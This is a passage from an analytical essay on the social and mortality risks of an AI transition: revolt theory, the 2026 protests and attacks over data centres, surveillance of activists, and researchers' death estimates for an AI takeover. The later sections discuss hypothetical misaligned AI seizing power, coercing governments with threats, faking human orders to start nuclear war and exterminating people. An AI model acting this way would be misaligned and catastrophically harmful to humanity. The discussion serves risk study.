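Such beliefs change history only when people organise around them. Jedlička gives the example of Karl Marx, whose theory of class conflict inspired movements that tried to make it come true, while his opponents organised to stop them. Jedlička expects people to organise against each other over AI in the same way, with those it has harmed on one side and those whose livelihoods depend on it on the other. He sees early signs in union action, such as the 2023 strike by Hollywood writers, who demanded rules on how studios could use AI.

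Early choices can also become hard to reverse, which economists call lock-in. In 1846 the British Parliament settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks, and later builders had to follow its decision. Decisions about whether to publish AI models openly, or which instructions a model must refuse, could last just as long. Lock-in could preserve a good safety rule or a country's dependence on systems that it later wanted to remove.

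Jedlička doubts that people everywhere would lose influence in the same way, because regimes differ. The European Union's job protections and welfare systems might soften the loss of work enough to prevent serious unrest. China's Communist Party can control how companies introduce AI and what people hear about it. The United States has relied more on voluntary rules. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that countries which hold back on AI may become too weak to matter.

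The last force is psychological reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that people feel someone is taking away. A person who grows up with an AI carer that constantly watches and corrects them might come to hate such systems. But another child might become attached to the carer and later defend it, so the same product could add people to both sides of a conflict over AI.

Jedlička is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice what was happening and stop it. They answer that losing influence in one part of society makes it harder to resist in the others. They may be right about how the struggle would end, but they leave out the struggle itself. That is a serious omission for an estimate of transition risk, because even a failed revolt can kill people.

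### An upheaval before the technology arrives

Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean social upheaval that comes before a technological breakthrough, whereas most writers who use the word "singularity" expect the breakthrough first. The term applies only when people's response to the AI they expect becomes strong enough to change how companies develop it, how people use it or who governs it, so not every protest or delayed law counts.

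If enough people believed a forecast that superintelligence was close, they might stop it from coming true by electing a government that closed the laboratories, or by storming the laboratories themselves. The upheaval could also fail, and the technology could arrive anyway in a country that had just been through a civil conflict. De Garis's war between Cosmists and Terrans, which would start before anyone had built an artilect, would be an extreme case of such a conflict.

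The idea's main weakness is that Jedlička doesn't say how to recognise the threshold. A national ban on new data centres would probably cross it, but a two-year delay to a single data centre might not. He gives no probabilities, and says only that these forces might work over years or decades. His paper is a good reason to include revolt in forecasts, but it doesn't provide a way to decide how much weight to give it.

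### Why revolts are hard to predict

Jedlička is cautious partly because even experts and participants often fail to see a revolution coming. He cites two theories that help explain this.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter assumed that each person joins a riot once a certain number of others, that person's threshold, have joined. If 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 will start a riot alone, perhaps by breaking a window. That brings in the person with a threshold of 1, those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and the rest follow one by one until all 100 are rioting.

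If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, which is too small a change for an opinion poll to detect. A newspaper might describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as peaceful citizens with one troublemaker, though the two crowds are almost identical.

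The example also shows how surveillance might prevent protest without changing anyone's opinion. If it made protest slightly riskier, so that every threshold rose by one, nobody would act. Arresting the first person in advance would have the same effect. Real crowds are less fragile, because several people usually share each threshold and friends often join together. A government also can't be sure whom to arrest, and a brutal arrest could anger other people and lower their thresholds.

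The economist Timur Kuran, in *Sparks and Prairie Fires* (1989), added that people hide their opinions when it is dangerous to share them. A government can look popular even when most of its citizens privately want it gone, and each of them may think they are almost alone. When a few speak out, others discover how many agree with them, and support for the government can collapse within days. In January 1917, less than two months before the tsar fell, Lenin told an audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the coming revolution.

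So a calm public would be weak evidence that people accepted a transfer of power to AI. A government that could use AI to read private messages and chatbot conversations might learn how unpopular it was long before its citizens learned how many others shared their discontent. But people who knew this would hide their views from machines too, which would make the information less reliable. Jedlička suggests that a sufficiently advanced AI might be able to predict upheavals that humans cannot, or start them on purpose.

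### When a revolt helps and when it backfires

A revolt could stop a loss of control by forcing a government to limit automation, or by replacing it with one that would. It doesn't have to win outright. The army put down the Swing riots, but they still delayed the adoption of the threshing machine. But a failed revolt may strengthen the existing order, because a frightened government may respond by giving AI more power. Local officials in China did this on a small scale when they bought facial recognition after unrest.

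Whether a revolt would reduce the risk overall depends heavily on its chance of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has a 30 percent chance of permanently losing control to AI systems if nobody revolts. In this example, a successful revolt would lower the chance to 10 percent, and a failed one would raise it to 50 percent.

| Chance that the revolt succeeds | Historical rate it matches | Chance of losing control |
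|---|---|---|
| 53 percent | Nonviolent campaigns, 1900 to 2006 | 29 percent |
| 34 percent | Upper limit for nonviolent revolutions since 2010 | 36 percent |
| 8 percent | Violent revolutions since 2010 | 47 percent |

With these numbers, a revolt lowers the danger only if it has a better than even chance of success. The historical rates come mostly from attempts to overthrow a government or win independence, so they may be too low for a movement that wants one law about AI. They could also be too high if automated police are harder to win over than human ones. The table leaves out deaths in the revolt itself, and including them would strengthen the case against violence.

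Timing also matters, because workers may lose their bargaining power and governments may stop needing human police. Beraja and colleagues found that local police forces in China hired fewer officers in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that a larger share of the new hires worked at desks.

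## 2026: Threats, attacks and protests over AI, and how governments responded

Most people who campaigned against AI in 2026 did so lawfully, often to stop a data centre near their homes. A much smaller number sent threats, set fires or fired shots. American police and intelligence agencies began watching both groups, and critics warned that treating protesters as suspects could push some towards violence.

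### Campaigns against data centres

Opposition to data centres spread online, according to the Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026). People who lived near the centres posted about polluted water, higher electricity bills, constant noise and the lack of new jobs. Other communities read these posts and tried to stop local projects before construction began. Fortune (2026) reported one resident's complaint to local media that a utility's customers, rather than the developer, pay for new infrastructure.

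Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American data center projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) gives a figure of $156 billion for all of 2025. Data Center Watch, which the company 10a Labs runs, also counted 833 active opposition groups in 49 states by the end of March, up from 396 at the end of 2025.

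These totals combine cancelled projects with delayed ones, so a project that starts a few months late can count as much as one that never starts. A developer that loses in one county may also build in the next. Some of the growth in groups could come from better counting, since a campaign is easier to find once newspapers cover it, but a doubling in three months is still too large to dismiss.

The campaigns also reached state governments. Fourteen states were considering moratoriums on new data centres while they studied the effects on local communities, according to *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026).

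Similar disputes arose abroad. In February 2026 residents held Malaysia's first protest at a data centre construction site, over concerns about health and the environment. Opponents went to court in the Spanish region of Aragon, where Amazon and Microsoft have built a European hub. The Soufan Center found that people there were mostly angry at their elected officials rather than at the foreign companies.

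Few of these complaints concern the loss of human control, and job losses are only one of them. The Luddites and the Swing rioters were workers defending their incomes, but many of the people at these council meetings are neighbours worried about their water and their electricity bills. That makes the movement broader, because people can join without having lost a job, but it may also make opponents easier to satisfy. If a company paid for its own power supply and built somewhere quieter, many of them might stop protesting, even though the AI systems inside the building would be the same.

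### What polls show

A Gallup poll found that 70 percent of Americans opposed building data centres in their area, according to the news aggregator Ground News. *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) gives a lower figure, 52 percent, for people who worry about AI itself. The two questions differ, but the gap is what one would expect if some people dislike data centres more than AI.

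Americans also have little faith in the people in charge of AI. In a survey that Anthropic published in June 2026, only 15 percent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. Abrams cites a poll in which 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, one of the lowest figures in the world. In a January poll, twice as many voters agreed as disagreed that the Trump administration was too close to big technology companies.

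Distrust could lead people to vote, protest or give up. Very few turn to violence, but there is some evidence of a link. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), an article for a research network on extremism, cites a study that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. This doesn't show that the fear causes the support, since a person who distrusts every institution might report both. Saying in a survey that violence can be justified is also very different from committing it.

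### The attacks of late 2025 and early 2026

*War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026), an analysis for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, lists a series of attacks and one arrest in Europe and the United States.

| Date | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Meudon, France | An anarchist cell set fire to the construction site of an AI data centre |
| January 2026 | Berlin | An attack on power cables cut off 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses, and the anarchist network Vulkangruppe claimed responsibility |
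| 3 April | Rome | Police arrested a 26-year-old man on suspicion of preparing terrorist acts against technological society |
| 6 April | Indianapolis | Someone fired 13 shots at the home of a city councillor who supported a data centre |
| 7 April | Pisa, and the area around Bourges in France | Anarchist cells claimed attacks on a university technology centre and on electrical sites that supply arms factories |
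| 10 April | San Francisco | A man threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive |

Lubrano sees no coordinated international campaign. The attackers were mostly individuals and small cells who chose similar targets for different reasons. Vulkangruppe has attacked railways, power lines and other infrastructure since 2011, long before chatbots were widely known, and it said the Berlin attack was directed against both fossil fuels and AI data centres. The French cell objected to surveillance and to weapons used in Gaza. Counting them all as attacks on AI would exaggerate how much AI had changed this kind of violence, though the two American cases are more clearly new.

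In Indianapolis, the attacker left a note that read "No data centers". The shots did not injure the councillor, Ron Gibson, or his son. Gibson had recently backed a data centre in a residential neighbourhood, and many of his constituents had objected peacefully.

Prosecutors accuse a 20-year-old Texan of the attack on Altman's home. They allege that the device set an outside gate alight and that less than an hour later he threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill the people inside. According to HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman's Home* (2026), the federal complaint alleges that he had travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman. Police found a document on him with the names and addresses of other AI executives.

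He faces federal charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm, and state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, the Associated Press (2026) reported. His lawyer called the case "a property crime at best" because nobody was injured, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). At a hearing on 8 July, the defence attributed his actions to acute psychosis and the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Police had also looked for a possible accomplice, a woman who phoned his hotel to request a late checkout, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026).

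The Soufan Center traces his online posts from an interest in AI safety to a belief that AI threatened human existence, and then to praise for martyrdom. De Garis gave his Terrans a similar motive for killing, but a company with thousands of employees can replace its chief executive, and its competitors would continue developing AI anyway. If the defence is right about the psychosis, the case is weaker evidence of where such beliefs usually lead. The accused had belonged to a group that wants to pause AI development. That group and many other organisations critical of AI distanced themselves from the attack.

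The Soufan Center found a limited but noticeable number of supportive messages, far fewer than after the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare was killed in December 2024. GNET (2026) reported that AI researchers, who are less well known than chief executives, had also received threats.

Local officials had less protection than either group. Some of the most threatening language the Soufan Center found online concerned local decisions about data centres. In September, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) described threats to officials across the United States and arrests of residents at public meetings. Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out, because a part-time councillor who receives them may resign or stop voting on data centre projects.

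In June the FBI announced that it had stopped a plot to attack a sports event at the White House with explosive drones. Abrams links the plot to the same trend, but the link is weak. It is based on one suspect's contact with an anti-government group that had several complaints, one of which was data centres' use of water.

### Whether opposition to AI could become a terrorist cause

By October, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, had studied the possibility of anti-AI terrorism. Its study, *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe 2026), compares the record of anti-AI violence with how earlier terrorist causes emerged.

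In *Beyond Misuse*, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a scholar of political violence, groups the grievances that AI creates into three areas: the economy, the power of the state and other institutions, and people's social and personal lives. He argues that two further problems make these grievances more likely to lead to violence. The first is an "accountability gap". Suppose an AI system wrongly rejects a woman's claim for disability benefits. The official followed the system's recommendation, the ministry bought the system from a contractor, and the contractor built it on another company's model. She has no obvious person to blame, so she may direct her anger at whoever is most visible. The second problem is that companies introduce AI faster than legislatures and courts can deal with complaints about it.

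He also expects targets to change as technology executives hire bodyguards. Attackers may turn to people who are easier to reach, such as councillors who vote on building permits. The threats to local officials fit this prediction, but the timing of the April attacks does not. The shooting in Indianapolis came four days before the attack on Altman's home, so the gunman was not responding to tighter security that followed it.

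The explanation accounts better for why many people are angry than for which of them will become violent. Millions of people have these grievances, but only a handful have attacked anyone. Similar movements have also faded. Individualists Tending Towards the Wild, a Latin American network that opposes technological civilisation, claimed 48 attacks after it emerged in 2011, including the killing of a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico, but has been less active in recent years. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombing campaign against technology killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1996, gained admirers but never a mass movement.

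One difference in 2026 is that leaders of the AI industry agree with part of the attackers' argument. Abrams points out that Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the technology could "go quite wrong". Companies also tell people that AI will transform their lives whatever they do. Combs reports in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (2026) that such talk can create a sense of desperation. Someone who believes both that AI may kill everyone and that no vote can stop it has less reason to rely on politics. Governments could weaken the second belief by showing that votes and objections change what companies build.

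Lubrano expects frequent sabotage to continue and thinks the attack on Altman's home could inspire others. The Soufan Center thinks the scale of violent resistance will become clear only as AI displaces more workers. In 2025, demonstrators in Kathmandu set fire to a data centre during protests over corruption and unemployment, disrupting internet access across Nepal, according to The Soufan Center (2025). It was not an AI data centre, but the episode suggests that a crowd angry about something else could attack one.

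### What police and intelligence agencies did

In spring 2026 the magazine WIRED obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and fusion centres, where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried* summarises the findings. A growing number of the reports connected hostility to AI with possible domestic terrorism. Some used the term "anti-tech violent extremism", which does not appear in either federal agency's public reports on domestic extremism.

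One of the reports discussed the trial of the alleged leader of a group that holds extreme views about AI and is allegedly linked to several murders. Several fusion centres also tracked town halls and budget meetings where residents complained about data centres.

The officials' case begins with the attacks. Within one week in April, two people went to the homes of people they blamed for AI. The New York police's intelligence bureau predicted that disruption from AI over the next five years could lead to large protests, and that some of these could turn into unrest and violence. That forecast is reasonable, and a police force that ignored it would be failing at its job. The man accused of attacking Altman's home had posted regularly in an online group, so someone paying attention might have noticed the change in him. But the FBI told Gizmodo that it investigates people who commit or intend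 to commit violence and other federal crimes, and watching a budget meeting goes beyond that.

The administration's wider policies made the critics more suspicious. It strongly supports the AI industry, and a presidential memorandum had directed federal agencies to focus on political violence by groups with "anti-American" and "anti-capitalist" views. Its new counterterrorism strategy also named violent left-wing extremists among the main threats to the country.

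In September the Justice Department warned that anyone whose public activity, including demonstrations, furthers the goals of a foreign power must notify the government or risk prosecution. Two days earlier, President Trump had begun posting that opposition to AI was a conspiracy that led back to China. The journalist Ken Klippenstein connects the two in *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"* (2026), but he acknowledges that the warning does not identify any particular protests, so the connection is an inference. Even so, residents who had read the president's posts might well hesitate to protest.

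AI companies took their own precautions. Major firms hired national security and counterterrorism experts, according to AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change — with violence*. On 10 September Krištopaitytė reported that Anthropic was developing a system to track anti-AI activism. If the report is accurate, whether the system is justified depends largely on what it tracks. After the attack on a competitor's chief executive, any AI company has good reason to look for threats against its staff. Keeping files on people who lawfully campaign against the company would be much harder to justify, and the constitutional limits on American police mostly do not apply to private firms.

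### Whether surveillance prevents violence or provokes it

One civil-liberties objection to broad surveillance is that people are entitled to complain to their council without appearing in an intelligence report. Another, made by Abrams and Lubrano, is that it would seem to confirm extremists' belief that the government and technology companies are working together against the public. Lubrano wants governments to engage with peaceful critics while protecting likely targets. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, says that campaigns such as Pause AI and Stop AI reflect genuine public concern and do not necessarily lead to radicalisation.

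Violent people are so rare in this movement that even an accurate method of finding them would mostly find other people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the 833 groups has 50 active members, which makes 41,650 people, and that five of them will become violent. The police have a method that identifies 90 percent of the dangerous people and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the peaceful ones. The number of peaceful people it flags is

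41,645 × 0.01 ≈ 416

It also flags four or five dangerous people, so about 99 percent of the people investigated are harmless. If being investigated made one in a hundred of those 416 harmless people violent, the programme would create roughly as many attackers as it caught.

Nobody knows the figure for that last step. It could be close to zero, because people who never learn that the police investigated them have no investigation to resent. But secret programmes leak, as these reports did, and a leak can anger people whom the police never investigated. The rise in arson after the Swing trials also gives some support to the objection.

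Abrams recommends that police look for signs of violent intent rather than opposition to AI. In the example, if they investigated only people who had threatened somebody, and this cut the share of peaceful people flagged to 0.01 percent, they would investigate about four peaceful people instead of 416. But they would miss attackers who never made a threat. In Indianapolis, the only immediate clue to a motive was the note on the doorstep. Better protection for officials' homes would help in such cases without requiring any information about protesters.

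### Deaths, injuries and delayed buildings

Lubrano's account of the attacks between November 2025 and April 2026 includes no deaths or injuries. The police reports also discuss murders, but the victims included a landlord and a Border Patrol agent, so these are hard to count as attacks on AI, whatever the group believed about AI.

Other causes have been far deadlier. Over about a decade, right-wing extremists killed 112 people in the United States and left-wing extremists killed 13, according to an earlier CSIS study reported in The Week's *Political violence*. Attacks over AI are also few by comparison. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) classified seven incidents, or 9 percent of its total, as personal grievances, which implies nearly 80 plots and attacks in 2025. If 2026 had a similar total, the two American attacks in April would make up less than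 3 percent of it.

In Europe, left-wing and anarchist groups accounted for 36 percent of terrorist attacks in 2025, including failed and foiled ones, according to Europol figures that Lubrano cites. Their attacks mostly damage property and seldom hurt anyone. Researchers usually classify anti-technology attacks under anarchism, environmentalism or the far right, so no complete database of them exists, and there have probably been more than any published list includes. Lists are less likely to omit killings than fires, because killings attract more attention.

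The low toll so far is only weak evidence that it will stay low. The power cuts in Berlin show that a small group can affect tens of thousands of people, and a longer power cut in winter could kill patients who depend on medical equipment at home. The toll would already be higher if the shots in Indianapolis had hit the councillor or his son.

Lawful opposition has changed where companies build data centres and has sometimes stopped them from building. The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* describes it as starting to reshape the industry's plans. The opposition has not stopped the overall expansion, since AI infrastructure was still adding to American economic growth in the third quarter of 2026. Blocking a data centre also does little to limit the use of AI, because people can use systems that run in another county.

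By June, the Trump administration had issued an executive order on AI regulation, and House members of both parties had proposed a bill. Abrams treats these as signs that politicians can respond constructively to public anger, though other pressures may have mattered more.

Violent attacks have achieved much less than peaceful opposition. One of the most damaging, Vulkangruppe's sabotage of a Tesla factory near Berlin in 2024, stopped production for several days and, by Tesla's estimate, cost several hundred million euros. In the first three months of 2026, American residents who went to meetings and lobbied their representatives held up projects worth several hundred times that amount.

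## 2023 to 2026: Estimates of deaths in a transition compared with a single catastrophe

The violence over AI in 2026 was far too limited to show how many people a full transition might kill, so the only estimates are researchers' guesses. A few of these guesses cover deaths in an AI takeover separately from deaths in wars and other upheavals, which allows a rough comparison between a violent transition and a single catastrophe.

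### Christiano's guesses from 2023

In 2023 Paul Christiano, whose 2019 essay described how a war could make many AI systems fail together, published his probabilities for several bad outcomes. He defined powerful AI as AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22 percent |
| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI | 20 percent |
| Part of that 20 percent due to a takeover | 11 percent |
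| Part due to other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism | 9 percent |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46 percent |

The 22 percent is the sum of a 15 percent chance that systems built by people take over and a 7 percent chance that those systems don't, but build smarter ones that eventually do. The 46 percent adds the 9 percent for mass death from other causes and 15 percent for other permanent mistakes, such as creating a lasting dystopia.

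In his view, nearly half of the risk of mass death did not involve a takeover. By "most people" he meant more than half, and he thought the probability of most people dying was close to the expected share of humanity killed (the average over all outcomes, weighted by likelihood). With 8.2 billion people alive, 11 percent is about 900 million expected deaths and 9 percent is about 740 million.

The 9 percent also covers events outside a transition, such as a terrorist group releasing an AI-designed germ, which could cause a single catastrophe without any takeover. Some of the deaths in the 11 percent would be transition deaths, because they would happen while AI systems were still fighting for control.

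Christiano warned readers to treat his numbers as having "0.5 significant figures". He said he might answer 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after. Only the 15 percent had much to do with his job, and he advised people not to defer even to that. The gap between 11 and 9 percent therefore means very little, but Christiano, a leading researcher on takeover, thought mass death was about as likely from other causes as from takeover. He also admitted that he had loosely treated mass death from other causes as extinction. If humanity could recover from a war that killed most people, the 46 percent is somewhat too high.

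### Newer forecasts

The most systematic recent figures come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of AI experts, members of the public and people with strong forecasting records. It ran from 19 May to 10 June. One question concerned an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities:

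| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08 percent | 1 percent | 2 percent |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1 percent | 5 percent | 10 percent |

The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100, from any cause, at 15 percent if progress is rapid. Both optimists and pessimists thought faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before a larger one killed 10 percent of humanity.

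The survey question doesn't distinguish a war over AI from a takeover, or the death of 10 percent of people from the death of everyone. The answers therefore give only a minimum for expected deaths. A 10 percent chance that at least 10 percent of 8.2 billion people die means at least 82 million expected deaths.

Other recent figures are much higher and concern extinction. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He was supporting a colleague who had publicly resigned. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two more estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance at about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it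 at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

People who speak out about extinction are not a random sample of experts. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5 percent, and an average of 16.2 percent, for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median answer of between 40 and 60 percent to a similar question, and attributes much of the gap to who chose to attend. Averaging all these numbers would make no sense, because they cover different outcomes and periods.

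### Greenblatt's estimate of deaths after a takeover

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt assumed that misaligned AI systems had already seized effectively all power and estimated how many people would die. His expected death toll was about 50 percent of people, with a 25 percent chance of human extinction within 300 years. He called these "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic.

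His definition of death included some outcomes that other people might not count, such as an AI rewiring a person's brain without consent until they were effectively someone else. He distinguished three causes of death.

| Cause | Expected toll | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | About 25 percent of people die | 5 percent |
| Industrial expansion afterwards | About 30 percent of people die | 15 percent |
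| AI systems that actively want to kill or alter people | 8 percent chance of many deaths | 4 percent |

The figures for the takeover assume that industrial expansion does not cause extinction. The three extinction figures add up to about 25 percent. In the remaining 75 percent of cases, he thought about 35 percent of people would die:

25% + 75% × 35% ≈ 51%

He didn't show how he got the 35 percent, but his other numbers roughly produce it. Leaving out the cases of extinction, the takeover kills about 21 percent of people and industrial expansion about 16 percent. If hostility kills another 2 percent and the three causes are independent, the share who survive all of them is

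0.79 × 0.84 × 0.98 ≈ 0.65

The struggle for power accounts for a large part of the deaths even in this estimate, which assumes a successful takeover. In the 85 percent of cases where industrial expansion doesn't kill everyone, the takeover kills a quarter of humanity on average. That is 21 percent of humanity across all cases, or about two-fifths of the 51 percent. The share would be higher if the takeover also killed people in the other 15 percent of cases.

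If a takeover has a 22 percent chance of happening, as Christiano thought, and would kill half of humanity on average, the expected death toll is 11 percent of the population, the same as Christiano's own figure. The two men belong to the same small research community, so their agreement is weak evidence for the estimate.

### Whether an AI in control would bother to spare people

Most of the disagreement about Greenblatt's estimate concerns industrial expansion. AI systems with total control might build factories and power plants until the oceans boiled, even if harming people was not their goal. Greenblatt thought systems with no reason to keep people alive would kill everyone this way.

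But he also thought that sparing people would cost very little. An AI could move people into shelters, which would probably delay its expansion by less than a month. For an AI that planned to spread across many galaxies, this would cost less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. He put the chance that AI systems would have at least a slight reason to pay this cost at 85 percent. He then allowed a 20 percent chance that a slight reason would not be enough, for example because the AI was impatient or was racing against other AI systems:

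0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

That leaves about a 30 percent chance that expansion kills most people. He lowered it to 25 percent because some systems might care a lot about people or might not want to expand quickly.

The 85 percent depends partly on an unusual argument. An AI might spare people because it cared about them slightly, but it might also do so because someone else would reward it, such as an alien civilisation it expected to meet. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt tentatively attributed 60 percent of the case for slight concern to such trade. Nobody has any evidence about what aliens would pay for. One reader put the chance that AI systems would care even slightly at only 10 to 15 percent. If it were 12 percent, the same sum would give

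0.12 × 0.80 ≈ 0.10

and expansion would kill most people in about 90 percent of takeovers. Greenblatt himself later became less optimistic. He raised the chance that expansion kills most people to about 35 percent and the chance of something like extinction from it to about 25 percent. If his other numbers stay the same, the overall chance of extinction rises to about 35 percent and the expected toll to about 58 percent.

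### Why a weaker AI might kill more people

In a 2023 reply to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano argued that a very powerful AI could take over without killing many people, because they could do nothing to stop it. A weaker AI might carry out threats to make governments back down, or kill people because it had no other way to prevent them from fighting back. He thought the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover was conflict between powerful AI systems. An AI at war with an equal might strip the land people live on to gain a few days' advantage, which would hardly matter to an AI without rivals.

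Having many rogue systems also raises the danger because, even if most of them would gain nothing from mass death, one might improve its chances by releasing a deadly germ. A failed attempt could still kill millions. In the discussion of Greenblatt's estimate, one reader suggested that an AI with enough working robots could start a nuclear war by faking human orders, since radiation and hunger would harm people more than machines. Greenblatt thought a large nuclear exchange would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity.

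The AI might also need people. Human allies could guard its data centres, repair its machines and speak for it in public, and they would be less likely to help if it had just killed their relatives. Greenblatt pointed out that human coups are surprisingly bloodless and that avoiding bloodshed is often the leader's best strategy, and he thought the same would apply to AI. Other readers objected that coup leaders want a population to rule and foreign countries to trade with, while an AI may want neither. That is a good objection once the AI has enough robots, but until then the AI has practical reasons for restraint, and it can also wait. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the systems kill people only after they are secure. Greenblatt argued that killing people earlier would have risked a stronger human response without helping the takeover.

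Deaths may be highest when AI is strong enough to attempt a takeover but too weak to be sure of winning. AI could stay in this middle range for years during a slow takeover. Goldstein's bargaining model also applies to this range.

### The case for more deaths

Soares argued in 2023 that an AI with no concern for people would kill them all. He quoted Yudkowsky's phrase that people are "made of atoms which it can use for something else". The AI could burn plants and animals for energy, and the Earth would freeze if it surrounded the sun with solar collectors. It would also have reason to kill people to protect itself, because people who had built one superintelligence could build another to challenge it. Soares stressed that this argument applies only to a completely indifferent AI.

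He and Yudkowsky separately discuss whether an AI would be indifferent to people in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book. They think slight concern would probably not help, because an AI could care about people in many ways and very few of them would let people live well. An AI that liked people might redesign them to suit its other tastes, much as people who love nature might still remove the parasites. It might also care about all animals equally and build a paradise for nematode worms.

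These examples show that slight concern need not lead to a good life, but they are weaker evidence that it would lead to death, since people survive in several of them. Another reader's objection bears more directly on survival. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of their fruit budget on apples. An AI that slightly prefers living humans to no humans might likewise give them nothing, because it always has a better use for the same resources. Greenblatt answered that he meant a willingness to make small sacrifices, just as people would probably refuse to wipe out an alien species to gain one more galaxy. Neither side can test its view on an AI that has total power, so I would not rely much on the exact percentage from either.

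A later reply to Greenblatt, written in 2026, reached a higher figure by looking at resistance. People would not wait in their homes while the oceans heated up. They would fight, and then either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. Armies and hospitals keep deaths low until they fail, after which deaths rise very quickly. The reply gave these overall probabilities, which do not assume a takeover:

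- 63 percent that superintelligence kills less than 1 percent of people
- 8 percent that it kills between 1 and 99 percent
- 29 percent that it kills everyone or leaves only a tiny number alive in captivity

It then put expected deaths at around 89 percent if there is a takeover. The working isn't given, but the number fits if takeovers make up the last two groups and half of the people in the middle group die:

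(29 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ (29 + 8) ≈ 89%

This would mean that every takeover kills at least 1 percent of people. If 10 of the 63 percentage points were nearly bloodless takeovers, the result would fall to 33 ÷ 47, or about 70 percent. Part of the disagreement with Greenblatt may therefore be about which outcomes count as a takeover.

The reply compares takeovers with airliner accidents. Most of these accidents kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Large disasters don't always follow this pattern. The Black Death, for example, killed between a third and a half of Europe's people and then subsided. The comparison fits an AI that is trying to exterminate people better than it fits a war in which killing is a side effect.

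### Adding up the risk from each year

A conflict during the transition could start in any year, so its total chance depends on how long the transition lasts. If the chance is 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through 15 years without a conflict is 0.99 multiplied by itself 15 times, or 86 percent. The chance of at least one conflict is therefore

1 − 0.99<sup>15</sup> ≈ 14%

Adding 1 percent 15 times gives 15 percent, which is close to the correct answer, but this shortcut fails for larger risks. At 5 percent a year, it gives 75 percent instead of the correct 54 percent.

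The formula assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, but the experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected it to change. Their answers for rapid AI progress imply a chance of mass death of about 0.2 percent a year until 2050 and about 0.1 percent a year afterwards. A fair comparison also has to cover the same years for both risks. Over 15 years, a conflict with a 1 percent yearly chance is seven times as likely as an extinction with a 2 percent chance over the whole period, but comparing the 1 percent directly with the 2 percent would make the conflict look half as likely.

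### When a conflict is the greater danger

To compare the two risks by expected deaths, multiply the chance of each event by the share of people it would kill and by the world's population. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a conflict that kills 5 percent of people, and a 2 percent chance of extinction:

0.10 × 0.05 × 8.2 billion = 41 million

0.02 × 8.2 billion = 164 million

These inputs are illustrations, not forecasts. With these inputs, extinction is the greater danger even though the conflict is five times as likely. The next table varies the inputs for the conflict and keeps the probability of extinction at 2 percent.

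| Chance of conflict | Share of people killed | Expected deaths | Greater danger |
|---|---|---|---|
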